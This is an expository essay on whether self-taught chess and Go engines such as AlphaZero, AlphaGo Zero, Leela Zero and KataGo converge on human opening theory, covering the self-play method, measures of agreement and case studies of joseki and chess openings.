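# Do superhuman game engines converge on human strategy or depart from it?

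## Chess, Go, engines and how agreement is measured

Chess and Go are two-player board games without chance, in which both players see the whole position. Over centuries, players of each game built up *opening theory*, a shared body of recommended first moves and replies. An *engine*, a program that plays a game and evaluates its positions, beat the world champion at chess in 1997 and one of the strongest professionals at Go in 2016. Since 2017, some of the best engines have learned without seeing any human games. Such an engine has to work out its own opening moves, and comparing them with human opening theory shows where the two agree.

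The comparison is relevant to *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals, which are goals pursued because they help achieve something else. It is also relevant to the claim that capable optimizers will rediscover human-like *norms*, rules of conduct that members of a group follow and either expect others to follow or make them follow.

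### The two games

In chess each player tries to checkmate the opposing king, which means attacking it so that no legal move can save it. White moves first. A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and games between strong players often end in draws. Chess notation names each square by a letter for its column (a to h, from White's left) and a number for its row (1 to 8, from White's side). A square's name alone means a pawn move, so the opening move e4 advances the pawn in front of White's king two squares. A capital letter indicates any other piece, so Nf3 moves a knight to f3. White has 20 legal first moves, sixteen with pawns and four with knights, but most serious games begin with e4, d4, Nf3 or c4.

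Go has fewer rules than chess and a bigger board, 19 lines by 19, which cross at 361 points. The players take turns placing a stone on an empty point, Black first, and a stone never moves after that. A player captures a stone, or a connected chain of stones, by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Moving first helps, so White receives extra points, called komi, which normally include a half point to rule out draws. In *PGD* (2022), a large dataset of professional games, Black's win rate is 9% higher with a komi of 4.5 than with one of 7.5. An engine's evaluation of a Go opening therefore applies to a particular komi.

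Strong Go players start in the corners, where the edges of the board close off territory on two sides. They name a corner point by counting lines in from the two nearest edges. A stone on the 3-3 point secures the corner at once, but it is so close to the edges that it has little effect on the rest of the board. A stone on the 4-4 point has more influence toward the centre but leaves the corner open to invasion at 3-3. The 3-4 point, which is closer to one edge than the other, is a compromise between the two.

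When an opponent approaches a corner stone, the two players often follow a *joseki*, a standard sequence of moves in that corner that is considered fair to both. Typically one player gets the territory in the corner and the other gets a wall of stones facing outwards. This fairness is judged only within that corner, so a joseki that suits one arrangement of the other three corners can be a mistake in another. Choosing the right one is a large part of opening skill.

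Opening theory saves players thinking time by giving them analysis they could not repeat during a timed game. But players also copy each other, so a move's popularity may reflect fashion as well as quality. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (2023) treats openings as a cultural trait, like a dialect, and models how often players chose each available move in 3.45 million games from 1971 to 2019. Beheim, Thigpen and McElreath did a similar study in 2014 of the first move in about 31,000 games of Go. If part of opening theory is habit, an engine that ignores that part has not necessarily shown that the human moves are bad.

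### From handwritten rules to self-play

The older design for a chess program has two parts. A search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function assigns a number to each position the search reaches. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way. So did the 2016 version of Stockfish, an open-source engine that the AI company DeepMind later used as a benchmark.

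*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how that version of Stockfish worked. Its evaluation was a weighted sum of handwritten features, including piece values, pawn structure, mobility and king safety. Its developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The search assumed that each side would pick its best move, and it used alpha-beta pruning to skip any line provably worse than one it had already found. Before applying the evaluation, the program played out pending captures and checks until the position was quiet. Human judgement enters an engine like this through the features. Because people wrote king safety into the evaluation, the engine guarding its king is weak evidence that any strong player would discover that strategy independently.

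The same approach failed in Go, where programs stayed around strong amateur level for years. One advance came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising lines and deliberately leaves others unexamined. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks and beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. It used one network to propose moves and another to predict the winner, and had first trained on thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). Any resemblance between AlphaGo's openings and human ones could therefore come from those games.

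AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, learned without human games, starting from random play. Its only input was the positions of the black and white stones, and it merged AlphaGo's two networks into one. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero followed within weeks and applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

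### The self-play loop

*Self-play* is training in which a program learns from games against itself. In AlphaZero one turn of the loop, as Silver and colleagues describe it, goes like this:

1. The network takes in a position *s* and puts out two things. One is the *prior* **p**, the probability it gives to each move before any search. The other is the value *v*, an estimate of the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win.
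2. A Monte Carlo tree search starts from *s* and follows many simulated lines of play. At each step it favours moves with a high prior, a high average value so far and few earlier visits. The network evaluates the new positions that the search reaches, and those values feed back into the averages. The share of visits that each move has collected at the end gives a new set of probabilities, **π**.
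3. The engine picks a move according to **π**, does the same for the other side, and carries on until the game ends. The rules then supply the result *z*.
4. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ so that *v* comes closer to *z* and **p** closer to **π**. Formally, it lowers the quantity *l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖², in which the last term keeps the parameters from growing too large. The updated network plays the next games.

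The loop works because **π** comes from looking ahead and is therefore usually better than **p**. After retraining, the network can propose without searching a move that earlier took a search to find, and the next search starts from there. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network began generating the training games only if it won more than 55% of its games against the previous best. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually. Both added random noise to the prior so that the search would sometimes try moves the network rated as unlikely. The network's initial parameters are also random. A *random seed*, the starting value that fixes these chance elements, therefore identifies a training run, and different seeds give independent runs.

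In the 2017 experiments, AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, using games generated on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. It surpassed Stockfish at chess after four hours. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a fuller evaluation in which the finished system played 1,000 games against the 2016 champion version of Stockfish, winning 155 and losing six. AlphaZero examined about 60 thousand positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so it relied heavily on its network to choose moves.

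"From the rules alone" is a fair description of these systems, with some qualifications. AlphaGo Zero's designers used the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected, and the type of network they chose suits a game of local contacts between stones. KataGo, a later self-play engine for Go, gets somewhat more help. Its author, posting on a Go forum as lightvector, explained in *A new run of KataGo released* that the network receives a map of the stones caught, or catchable, in a ladder, a forced chase across the board that human beginners learn to read early. The network still has to learn how to use this information. None of these aids contains an opening move, so they do little to distort a comparison of openings, though they would matter more to a claim that KataGo had discovered ladders.

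### The engines of 2026

Stockfish is again the strongest chess engine, but its evaluation has little in common with the one AlphaZero beat. Version 16.1, released in 2024, replaced the last of the handwritten evaluation with neural networks. The notes to Stockfish 18 describe a program stronger than any human even on old hardware, and Stockfish 19 adds up to 44 points on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. At the Top Chess Engine Championship of January to April 2026, Stockfish beat a newcomer called Reckless 59–41 in the final, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. For years the other finalist had usually been Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine derived from AlphaZero. This time Leela came third in the qualifying division with 31 points, behind Stockfish with 35 and Reckless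 with 34, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*.

Championship games are poor evidence of which openings engines would choose, because the organisers impose the openings. In the 2023 final, a specialist, Jeroen Noomen, picked the starting lines, and *Season 25 superfinal statistics* (2023) notes that the engines had almost no freedom to choose.

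KataGo is the standard open engine for Go. Its public training run began in November 2020, and its site lists more than 95 million training games, which volunteers generated on their own computers. A new large network joined the run in April 2026. More recently, KataGo gained networks built on the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. *Transformers are here*, a note from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that these networks misread complicated fights less often and run at about the same speed.

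A match in July 2026 gives some idea of how much stronger KataGo is than people. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human, beat it 2–1, but with a head start of two stones in every game. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) adds in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten professionals at this handicap before, and that few in the Go world had expected Shin to win. The Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) puts the handicap at about 17 points in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and notes that KataGo had only 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. In the second game Shin chose a very long joseki, the "flying knife", to settle a large part of the board early and leave the engine less room to catch up.

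### Three comparisons

Writers who ask whether engines agree with people can mean any of three comparisons, which do not test the same thing.

Strategies shared by a self-taught engine and people who never saw an engine must have been discovered independently, since neither could have copied the other. Go suits this comparison because professionals had little to learn from programs before 2016. Chess is harder to use because players had studied with strong programs for years when AlphaZero appeared. Silver and colleagues looked in AlphaZero's games for twelve common human openings, drawn from an online database as it stood in 2017. Some of that human practice already reflected the influence of engines, though only older, handwritten ones. Earlier games avoid this problem. The historical sample in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) starts with a game from Valencia in 1475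 and includes 9,615 games from the second half of the nineteenth century.

Comparing human play before and after engines became available can show what people learned. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) describes how Korean professionals used to study top players' games and discuss them with one another, then turned to AI programs as tutors. *PGD* found that professionals' moves matched an AI's preferred moves much more often after 2016. The rise was steepest in the first 50 moves, and the paper attributes it to imitation because the later phases of a game are hard to imitate. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) summarizes other before-and-after studies, which link exposure to AI with better and more novel moves but also with convergence onto fewer patterns. These findings are good evidence that professionals can learn the engines' moves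 and think them worth learning. They cannot show that people would have found those moves unaided, because the professionals may have copied them.

Comparing engines with each other tests how much choice the game leaves. If independent training runs keep settling on the same opening, there is probably little choice. But if equally strong runs settle on different openings, several are good, and humans who depart from one engine may simply have chosen another good option. This test requires independent runs, and today's leading engines are often not independent. Stockfish's developers trained version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had rescored, so some of its agreement with Leela comes from that training data. KataGo's 900-odd public networks belong to one continuing run, which itself continued an earlier one, and an outside contributor trained one of the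 strong 2026 networks mostly on KataGo's public data. If ten of these networks recommend the same corner move, their agreement is closer to one independent result than to ten.

So only two of the comparisons, self-taught engines with engine-free humans and separately trained engines with each other, can test independent rediscovery.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is *exact match*, or how often a player plays the engine's first choice. The coincidence rate in *PGD* is an exact-match measure. Such measures need to account for equivalent moves. For example, the four 4-4 points on an empty Go board are equivalent by symmetry, so counting them as different moves would overstate disagreement.

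*Loss in expected score* is the expected score of the engine's best move minus that of the move played. The expected score is a player's average result, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. AlphaZero's value *v* runs from −1 to +1, so (*v* + 1)/2 converts it to an expected score. In Go without draws, the expected score is the probability of winning, which AlphaGo Zero was trained to maximise.

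Suppose an engine gives three moves expected scores of 0.55, 0.54 and 0.40, and an expert plays the second. The exact-match score is zero, but the loss in expected score is only 0.55 − 0.54 = 0.01, or one point in a hundred games. If the expert had played the third move, the exact-match score would still be zero, but the loss would be 0.15. Exact match therefore gives a nearly perfect choice and a serious mistake the same score. It is also fragile, because a second training run or a longer search could easily reverse the order of the top two moves and turn the expert's miss into a match.

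*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* used an AI program to score 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals and found that their sub-optimal choices resulted in a 3.5% loss in win probability. Loss measures how good moves are but not how similar they are, since two strong players with opposite styles can both lose almost nothing. The engine that scores the moves can also be wrong. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) reports that Haque and colleagues checked Leela Chess Zero against chess endgames whose perfect solution is known. More training and deeper search both helped, but in some cases the network alone suggested the right move and a small search then switched to a wrong one, and some five-piece endgames remained far too hard for the engine. When a human finds the correct move in a position the engine gets wrong, that move counts as an error. Small losses measured by a single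 engine therefore deserve little weight.

*Entropy* is the usual measure of how many options remain open. If a player or a population chooses option *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the entropy in bits is *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*. Raising 2 to the power *H* gives the *effective number of variants*, which is the number of equally common options that would have the same entropy. Two moves played equally often have an entropy of 1 bit and count as two variants. If one is played in 90% of games and the other in 10%, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits and the effective number to about 1.4.

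*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* measures the entropy of White's first move, which would be 4.32 bits if all 20 moves were equally likely. After training, the priors of three AlphaZero runs with different seeds had entropies of 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to roughly seven to eight equally likely moves. The human games range from 0.33 to 1.87 bits, equivalent to 1.3 to 3.7 moves. The AlphaZero and human figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that AlphaZero is more open-minded. A prior is the set of probabilities one network assigns to moves before it searches, and the search may then settle on the same move every time, whereas the human figure pools the final decisions of many people. Entropy also doesn't measure *which* moves are played, so two groups can have identical entropy and no opening in common.

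Entropy can also be used to estimate how many longer opening lines are playable. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) compared the entropy of AlphaZero's opening tree with that of uniformly random legal moves. The result supports an earlier proposal by Iida and colleagues that the number of playable lines is about the square root of the number of legal ones. By that rule, about a thousand out of a million legal sequences would be worth considering, so most lines are ruled out, but players can still choose many different ones without anyone being wrong.

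All of these measures also depend on how finely one describes the play. If one Go player opens at 4-4 and another at 3-4, they disagree on the exact move, but their expected scores may be almost the same, and they agree that the corners come first. Coarser descriptions make agreement easier to find and less surprising. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* introduces a fairly coarse measure called *strategic tension*. It uses a matrix to record how strongly the unresolved parts of a position depend on one another, then takes the matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, as a single score for the whole board. Two players could have the same score throughout a game without ever choosing the same move.

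## AlphaGo Zero and the corner openings of Go

Human players developed joseki, the standard corner sequences in Go, before strong engines existed, so AlphaGo Zero's corner play can test whether an engine rediscovers them independently. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues followed that play through a three-day training run of 4.9 million games.

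### The joseki timeline

The AlphaGo Zero researchers first took five joseki common in professional play, including the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer, and noted when each first appeared in the self-play games. All five appeared, counting rotated and mirrored versions as the same sequence. The agreement is detailed, since a match requires stones on the same points.

The corner sequence that AlphaGo Zero played most often changed during training. After 10 hours it was a weak move. A play on the 1-1 point, at the very tip of the corner, where a stone surrounds almost no territory, was also the most common for a time. After 47 hours the most common was an invasion at the 3-3 point, in a form that professionals also use. AlphaGo Zero later preferred a variation that was new to human players.

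David Silver, who led the project, made a broader claim in a 2020 interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). He said that the system discovered all the joseki people played and then began to discard some, such as the knight's move pincer. The AlphaGo Zero paper documents only five joseki, which the researchers chose from a much larger stock. A joseki's first appearance is also weak evidence that the system had learned to favor it, because the training games contain deliberate randomness and a short sequence can appear before the network has any preference for it.

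In the paper's sample games, AlphaGo Zero's overall play also seems to develop as a human student's does. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of influence, territory and life-and-death (whether a surrounded group can avoid capture). After 70 hours, it played a balanced game with several fights, which White won by half a point.

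Ladders are an exception to this pattern. Human beginners learn them from a few examples, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) studied the problem using their own reimplementation of AlphaZero at Facebook. They tested successive versions on 100 ladder positions, and the error rate rose and fell throughout training. The program still made mistakes at the end of training, even with four times the usual search. They suspect that this type of network memorises particular ladders instead of learning the general rule.

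Facebook AI (2019) gives the search method as a second reason. A ladder can run for 30 moves or more, and the search samples a continuation at each step. If it picks the right one 95% of the time, it will follow a 30-move ladder to the end only about one time in five (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). A person sees that the pattern repeats and skips to the far side of the board.

### Predicting professionals and beating them

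To test the effect of training on human games, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. They tested both networks on positions from professional games and counted how often each network's top move, without search, matched the professional's move. They also measured how well each network predicted the winner.

| Network | Learned from | Matched the professional's move | Error in predicting the result |
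|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, 20 blocks | Amateur games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | 3 days of self-play | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 40 days of self-play | 51.3% | 0.180 |

A block is a group of layers, so the 40-block network is the larger one. The human-trained network predicted professional moves better than the self-taught one but predicted game results less accurately, as the paper's table shows, although its text states the reverse. The human-trained network was also the weaker player. With search added, the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

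Another experiment in the same paper supports this. Merging the separate move and value networks into one made the program slightly worse at predicting professional moves but raised its playing strength by around 600 Elo points.

Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". The table alone is not enough to show this. Even a network trained to imitate people missed the professional's move 46% of the time, partly because professionals differ among themselves. AlphaGo Zero, which had no reason to imitate anyone, matched the professional's move 90 to 94% as often as that network did. These are also exact-match rates for whole games, which include many forced replies that any competent player would find. The experiment does establish that a program can become much stronger without getting better at predicting human moves.

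Tian and colleagues compared ELF OpenGo's moves over the course of its training with those in 1,000 professional games from 2011 to 2015, before players could have learned from engines. The match rate levelled off at about 46% after roughly 125,000 of the 1.5 million training steps. But the program needed about a million steps to become as strong as an earlier prototype, which had beaten four of the world's top 30 professionals by 20 games to 0. So it made nearly all of its progress from moderate to superhuman strength without moving closer to human play or further from it overall.

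### The early 3-3 invasion

The most famous change to corner theory came from AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in online games around the start of 2017. Master used nearly the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but DeepMind had first trained it on human games and given it handcrafted features. Its games therefore show how self-play changed the play of a program already trained on human joseki.

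Suppose White has a single stone on a 4-4 point, D4, with nothing else nearby. (Go diagrams label columns with letters and rows with numbers, as in chess.) The textbook invasion goes as follows:

- **Moves 1 to 8.** Black invades at C3, the 3-3 point. White blocks at D3, Black pushes out along the left side, and White presses from outside. Black now has the corner, and White has a wall facing the rest of the board.
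- **Moves 9 and 10.** Black reaches under the wall at D2, and White stops the advance at E2.
- **Moves 11 and 12.** Black connects at C2, and White plays F3 to cover a weak point.

Lin (2017) writes in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* that strong players would have ridiculed this invasion against a lone 4-4 stone, because they thought White's wall was worth far more than Black's corner. They accepted it later in a game, for instance once White had extended along both sides and an approach from either direction was no longer useful.

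Master invaded the corner early, at move 19 against Kim Jiseok and move 29 against Gu Zihao, and stopped the corner sequence after its eighth move. Baker and Fan (2017) explain in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that leaving out the last four moves makes Black's corner slightly less secure, but Black can either escape along the left side or finish the sequence later, and White can't prevent both. In return, White doesn't get the stones at E2 and F3, so its wall is weaker. This is the only benefit of stopping early, because it is Black's turn after both move 8 and move 12 of the sequence, so Black doesn't save any time.

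Lin writes that everyone who learned the joseki had played those last exchanges automatically. Teachers had been condemning the whole sequence, but a large part of Black's loss came from four moves that Black did not have to play.

Li Zhe, a Chinese professional, took the idea further by arguing that the invasion takes away the 4-4 stone's base, the space along the edge where it could settle. A wall with no base can become a target. In one of Li's games, Black invaded at move 7 and then placed a stone to split White's position, after which it was hard to tell who was attacking whom. This reinterpretation of an engine's move came from a human, and other professionals soon adopted the invasion. In May 2017, Lin still thought it was too early to call the 4-4 opening itself a mistake.

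Master's other innovations reflect how the value of a corner result depends on the other stones on the board, rather than a general rule that people overrate walls. Players were already taught this dependence but had stopped applying it to some sequences. Baker and Fan report that in the "Magic Sword", a famously complicated joseki, Master often gave the opponent a powerful wall in exchange for territory. In one game, however, it left White three corners and built influence across the whole board. In another, it played six stones along the second line to keep White's groups apart, although according to a Go proverb, playing there leads only to defeat.

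### Move 37

An earlier version of AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, played move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth. Pressing from that height usually lets the opponent take a lot of territory underneath, so the attacker needs to gain enough in the centre to compensate.

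Silver says in *AI Finds A Way* that professionals first suspected the operator had made an error, and that the stone later helped form the pattern in the middle of the board that won the game. Marc Lanctot, who watched with DeepMind colleagues in London, recalls that Lucas Baker paused while explaining the games to the room and said the move was not one to expect from a human.

AlphaGo itself calculated the much-quoted 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose that move, according to a speaker quoted by Google Arts & Culture. The figure is a model's estimate, not a count of human moves in similar positions. Moves this unlikely are still a regular part of human play. If 200 points on the board each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, a player will choose one of them on 2% of turns. DeepMind gives the same probability for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee Sedol played and which helped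 him win.

The estimate also doesn't measure how good the move was. Move 37 would be strong evidence of a gap in human theory if engines agreed that every conventional move in that position was clearly worse. If the second-best move was nearly as good, the evidence is weaker, though the move was still surprising. Move 37 did refute the blanket rule against shoulder hits on the fifth line, since one good exception is enough to do that.

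### Do Go engines agree with one another?

Strong Go engines agree on some corner play, but even AlphaGo Zero and Master differed in detail.

361points' *AlphaGo Zero Patterns* (2017) describes a corner where one player ignores an approach to a 4-4 stone and the opponent then approaches from the other side as well. Human players had often answered by wedging a stone in, with examples going back to 1881, but none of AlphaGo's published games contain that answer. Master usually made a solid connection, which keeps the corner strong, while AlphaGo Zero preferred an attachment that strengthens the outside and leaves the corner weaker.

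AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, but the openings are not a good explanation for the result. According to a 2017 commentary on these games in the American Go E-Journal, the difference in winning percentage between two of the opening choices was probably "extremely small", with little or no effect on the final score. The commentary also called it unfortunate that Master had not been free to vary its choices.

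Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, offers a more independent check. Volunteers trained it from random play using AlphaGo Zero's published method. 361points' *Patterns And Their Evolution Over Time In Leela-Zero Training Games* (2018) counts corner patterns in up to 1,000 games from each of about 110 successive versions. The 3-3 invasion was very rare in the first third of the versions, then suddenly became popular. Patterns related to it were the 12 most common overall. The knight's move approach, a staple of human play, ranked 13th. The one-space enclosure, a pair of stones guarding a corner, rose to 2% of all patterns in one version but later declined relative to a two-space enclosure that AlphaGo also favoured.

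The continuations after the invasion were less stable. In the forum thread *Patterns across various versions of LeelaZero training*, sorin (2018) distinguished three. Leela Zero began with the old textbook ending, moved to Master's version, and then largely replaced that with the double hane, a sharper reply by the defender that was already a human joseki. Another player in the thread found no case of AlphaGo Zero choosing Master's version in its published games. Master, AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero therefore agree on invading at 3-3 but differ a few moves later.

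The person who made the counts wondered whether the shared patterns were "fundamental truths" of Go that people had missed or products of the training method. Bill Spight replied that he expected path dependence in both programs and human history, because early habits affect which positions come up and so what a player later learns. We can't use Leela Zero to distinguish these explanations, because it was trained by the same method as AlphaGo Zero, but the agreement between the two programs does rule out a fluke of one random seed.

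The order changed again in May 2018. 361points' *Facebook ELF Influence On LeelaZero Opening Patterns* reports that within two new versions of Leela Zero, the 3-3 invasion fell from the top of the list to 10th and then 12th place, replaced by approaches and pincers that people had played for decades. Early that month, the volunteers had begun matching Leela Zero against a version running ELF's network, but the article leaves open whether this caused the shift. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced KataGo, notes that Leela Zero trained on ELF data at various points. Agreement between Leela Zero and ELF from then on is therefore weak evidence that they found the same moves independently.

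KataGo did not use games from either program. It beat ELF in 246 games of one 400-game match and 254 of another. These results show that KataGo was strong, but not whether it played the same corner openings as ELF.

Engines have differed even on which player is ahead on an empty board. A player in the forum thread *Learning Elfish* found that, with a komi of 7.5, one version of ELF gave Black about a 52% chance of winning, while AlphaGo gave 46.7% and a Leela Zero network 46.5%. An engine with a constant bias towards Black could still rank Black's moves correctly, but a gap of more than five percentage points is a reason not to reject a joseki just because one engine rates it one or two points lower.

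Leela Zero kept several AlphaGo-era novelties, including the early 3-3 invasion, the two-space enclosure, and an attachment that AlphaGo had popularised as a follow-up to the knight's move approach. The invasion remained a normal option but was no longer the automatic first choice. Leela Zero also moved away from the continuation that Master, an earlier program, had played after the invasion, and AlphaGo Zero replaced Master's solid answer to the double approach.

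### A stage or sound knowledge?

One reading of the timeline is that human joseki are a stage: a learner finds them on the way up and leaves them behind. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* describes a program that discovered the standard joseki, then preferred its own inventions, and played in what Silver called a distinctly non-human style. The other reading is that joseki were sound and the engines refined them. Andy Okun and Andrew Jackson of the American Go Association leaned this way in Singh, Okun and Jackson (2017), in *Learning to play Go from scratch*, a commentary published with the AlphaGo Zero paper. They wrote that its openings and endgames "have converged on ours" and found only some of its middle-game judgements mysterious. (Jackson worked for Google, DeepMind's sister company.)

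Interpreting AlphaGo Zero's training as a series of stages relies on move frequencies, which exaggerate small differences in value. Its search concentrates on the move with the highest average value, even when the margin is narrow, so a joseki can nearly vanish from self-play even if playing it would barely lower the expected score.

A joseki can also disappear because it is too good for one player. Both players must cooperate to produce it, so it stops appearing once either has a better alternative, even if all the other player's moves were excellent. One player in the Leela Zero thread said Master's 3-3 continuation disappeared because it favoured the invader and defenders stopped allowing it.

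If playing like humans in general were only a stage in training, an engine's agreement with professional moves should rise and then fall. In ELF OpenGo, it rose and then levelled off. AlphaGo Zero's larger, stronger network matched professionals slightly more often than its smaller one. Both results cover whole games, so they could miss a decline confined to the corners. But Leela Zero also moved back towards older human corner patterns as it got stronger, which is some evidence against the idea that strong players abandon such patterns permanently.

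The historical record also supports refinement. Facebook AI used ELF OpenGo to analyse 87,000 professional games played from 1700 to 2018 and found that agreement with the engine tended to increase over the centuries. Nearly all of that period predates strong engines, so professionals were moving towards the engine's choices on their own. However, the published trend is for moves 60 to 120, and openings may not have followed it. Over his career, Honinbo Shusaku, a celebrated nineteenth-century player, moved away from ELF's choices in the early part of the game but closer to them in the middle game.

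Most of this evidence is better described as refinement. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *The Game Is Not over Yet*, suggest that human moves may be good and the engine's only slightly better each time, often for reasons that involve the whole board. Many small gains would be enough to produce a crushing win rate, even if no single joseki were a blunder. The early 3-3 invasion is the clearest exception, since professionals misjudged it for generations. The wedge against a double approach may be another, but its absence from AlphaGo's published games shows only that the engines chose other moves, not how much worse the wedge is.

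## AlphaZero and the openings of chess

Most of the Go evidence comes from single training runs, which can show that a self-taught engine reached a human opening but not whether another run would have reached it too. For chess, DeepMind researchers trained AlphaZero several times from different random seeds and compared the runs with each other and with human games.

### The twelve most popular human openings

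Silver and colleagues looked in AlphaZero's games for the twelve most popular human openings, each of which people had played more than 100,000 times. They tracked how often each one appeared in self-play during nine hours of training, or 44 million games, and concluded that AlphaZero had discovered all twelve independently and played them frequently. The table lists the openings with the line the trained program preferred from each. Three dots before a move mean Black plays it.

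| Opening | Moves | AlphaZero's preferred continuation |
|---|---|---|
| English Opening | 1.c4 | 1...e5, then an early ...d5 |
| Queen's Gambit | 1.d4 d5 2.c4 | 2...c6, the Slav |
| Queen's Pawn Game | 1.d4 Nf6 2.Nf3 | Queen's Gambit Declined |
| Queen's Pawn Game | 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 | Queen's Gambit Declined |
| King's Indian Defence | 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 g6 3.Nc3 | 3...d5, the Grünfeld |
| French Defence | 1.e4 e6 2.d4 d5 | 3.Nc3 Nf6 4.e5 |
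| Sicilian Defence | 1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 d6 | Najdorf, with 6.f3 |
| Sicilian Defence | 1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 Nc6 | 3.Bb5, the Rossolimo |
| Sicilian Defence | 1.e4 c5 2.Nf3 e6 | Taimanov |
| Ruy Lopez | 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 | The classical main line |
| Caro-Kann Defence | 1.e4 c6 | 2.d4 d5 3.e5 |
| Réti Opening | 1.Nf3 Nf6 | Queen's Gambit Declined |

Some of these discoveries are easier than others. The English Opening is a single move, and random play would produce about 110,000 Caro-Kanns in 44 million games. The Ruy Lopez with 3...a6 takes three moves by each side. With roughly 25 choices at each turn, there are about 244 million such sequences, so random play would probably never have produced this one. Its regular appearance is good evidence that AlphaZero rediscovered human openings, even down to the exact moves.

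The grandmaster Miguel Illescas (2018), who had worked on Deep Blue, described how AlphaZero's choice of openings changed during training. Among Black's defences to e4, the French was popular at about two hours. The Caro-Kann then replaced it, and the Ruy Lopez replaced the Caro-Kann around the sixth hour. The Queen's Gambit became popular early and kept becoming more so, while the English became noticeable in the fifth hour. Three of the twelve human favourites are Sicilians, but AlphaZero never played that defence much, apart from a brief rise in the 2...d6 version in the sixth hour.

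The French and the Caro-Kann declined in this run partly because AlphaZero played e4 less often as White, so the decline alone doesn't show that it learned to avoid them as Black. As Illescas points out, how often an opening appears depends on both players. If White plays e4 in half of all games and Black answers with the Caro-Kann 40% of the time, the Caro-Kann appears in 20% of games. If White then cuts e4 to 10%, the Caro-Kann drops to 4%, even though Black still answers e4 with it just as often.

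AlphaZero's results with the French are also evidence against the opening being refuted. Silver and colleagues had the trained program play 100 games against Stockfish from each of the twelve openings, half with each colour. As Black in the French, it won four and drew 46. As White it won 39 and drew 11, its best result from any of the twelve, but Illescas attributes part of that score to Stockfish's lack of an opening book and poor handling of blocked positions. In 181,500 games between players rated at least 2500, White scores between 54% and 57% in each of the twelve openings. Because human results differ so little between these openings, the changes in AlphaZero's favourites don't show that human players had been making serious mistakes.

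How closely AlphaZero agrees with human players also depends on whether one compares names, move orders or positions. Silver and colleagues count 1.d4 Nf6 2.Nf3 and 1.Nf3 Nf6 as separate openings, but AlphaZero's preferred lines from the two reach the same position after five moves by each side. Later in the openings, the program mostly followed current grandmaster practice. Illescas found nothing new in its Ruy Lopez and was struck that it had reached the Najdorf with 6.f3 and the Rossolimo unaided. It departed from common practice in the Slav, where its line offers a pawn with 5.g3 for long-term compensation, in a position with barely a hundred games in Illescas's database.

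These comparisons cannot reveal openings that AlphaZero invented, because the researchers selected all twelve by their popularity with people.

### Five centuries of games and a million training steps

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* avoids that restriction by comparing all 20 of White's possible first moves. The human sample has 135 games from before 1800, 1,175 from the next half century, and about 10,000 per decade from the twentieth century onward. From 1970 on, it consists of games by the highest-rated players. The researchers tracked AlphaZero's prior move probabilities across a million training steps in three runs with different seeds.

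Human players at first opened almost entirely with e4 and gradually added d4, c4 and Nf3, so the entropy of their first moves rose from 0.33 bits before 1800 to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero instead narrowed its choices, from 20 equally likely first moves to an effective number of about seven or eight.

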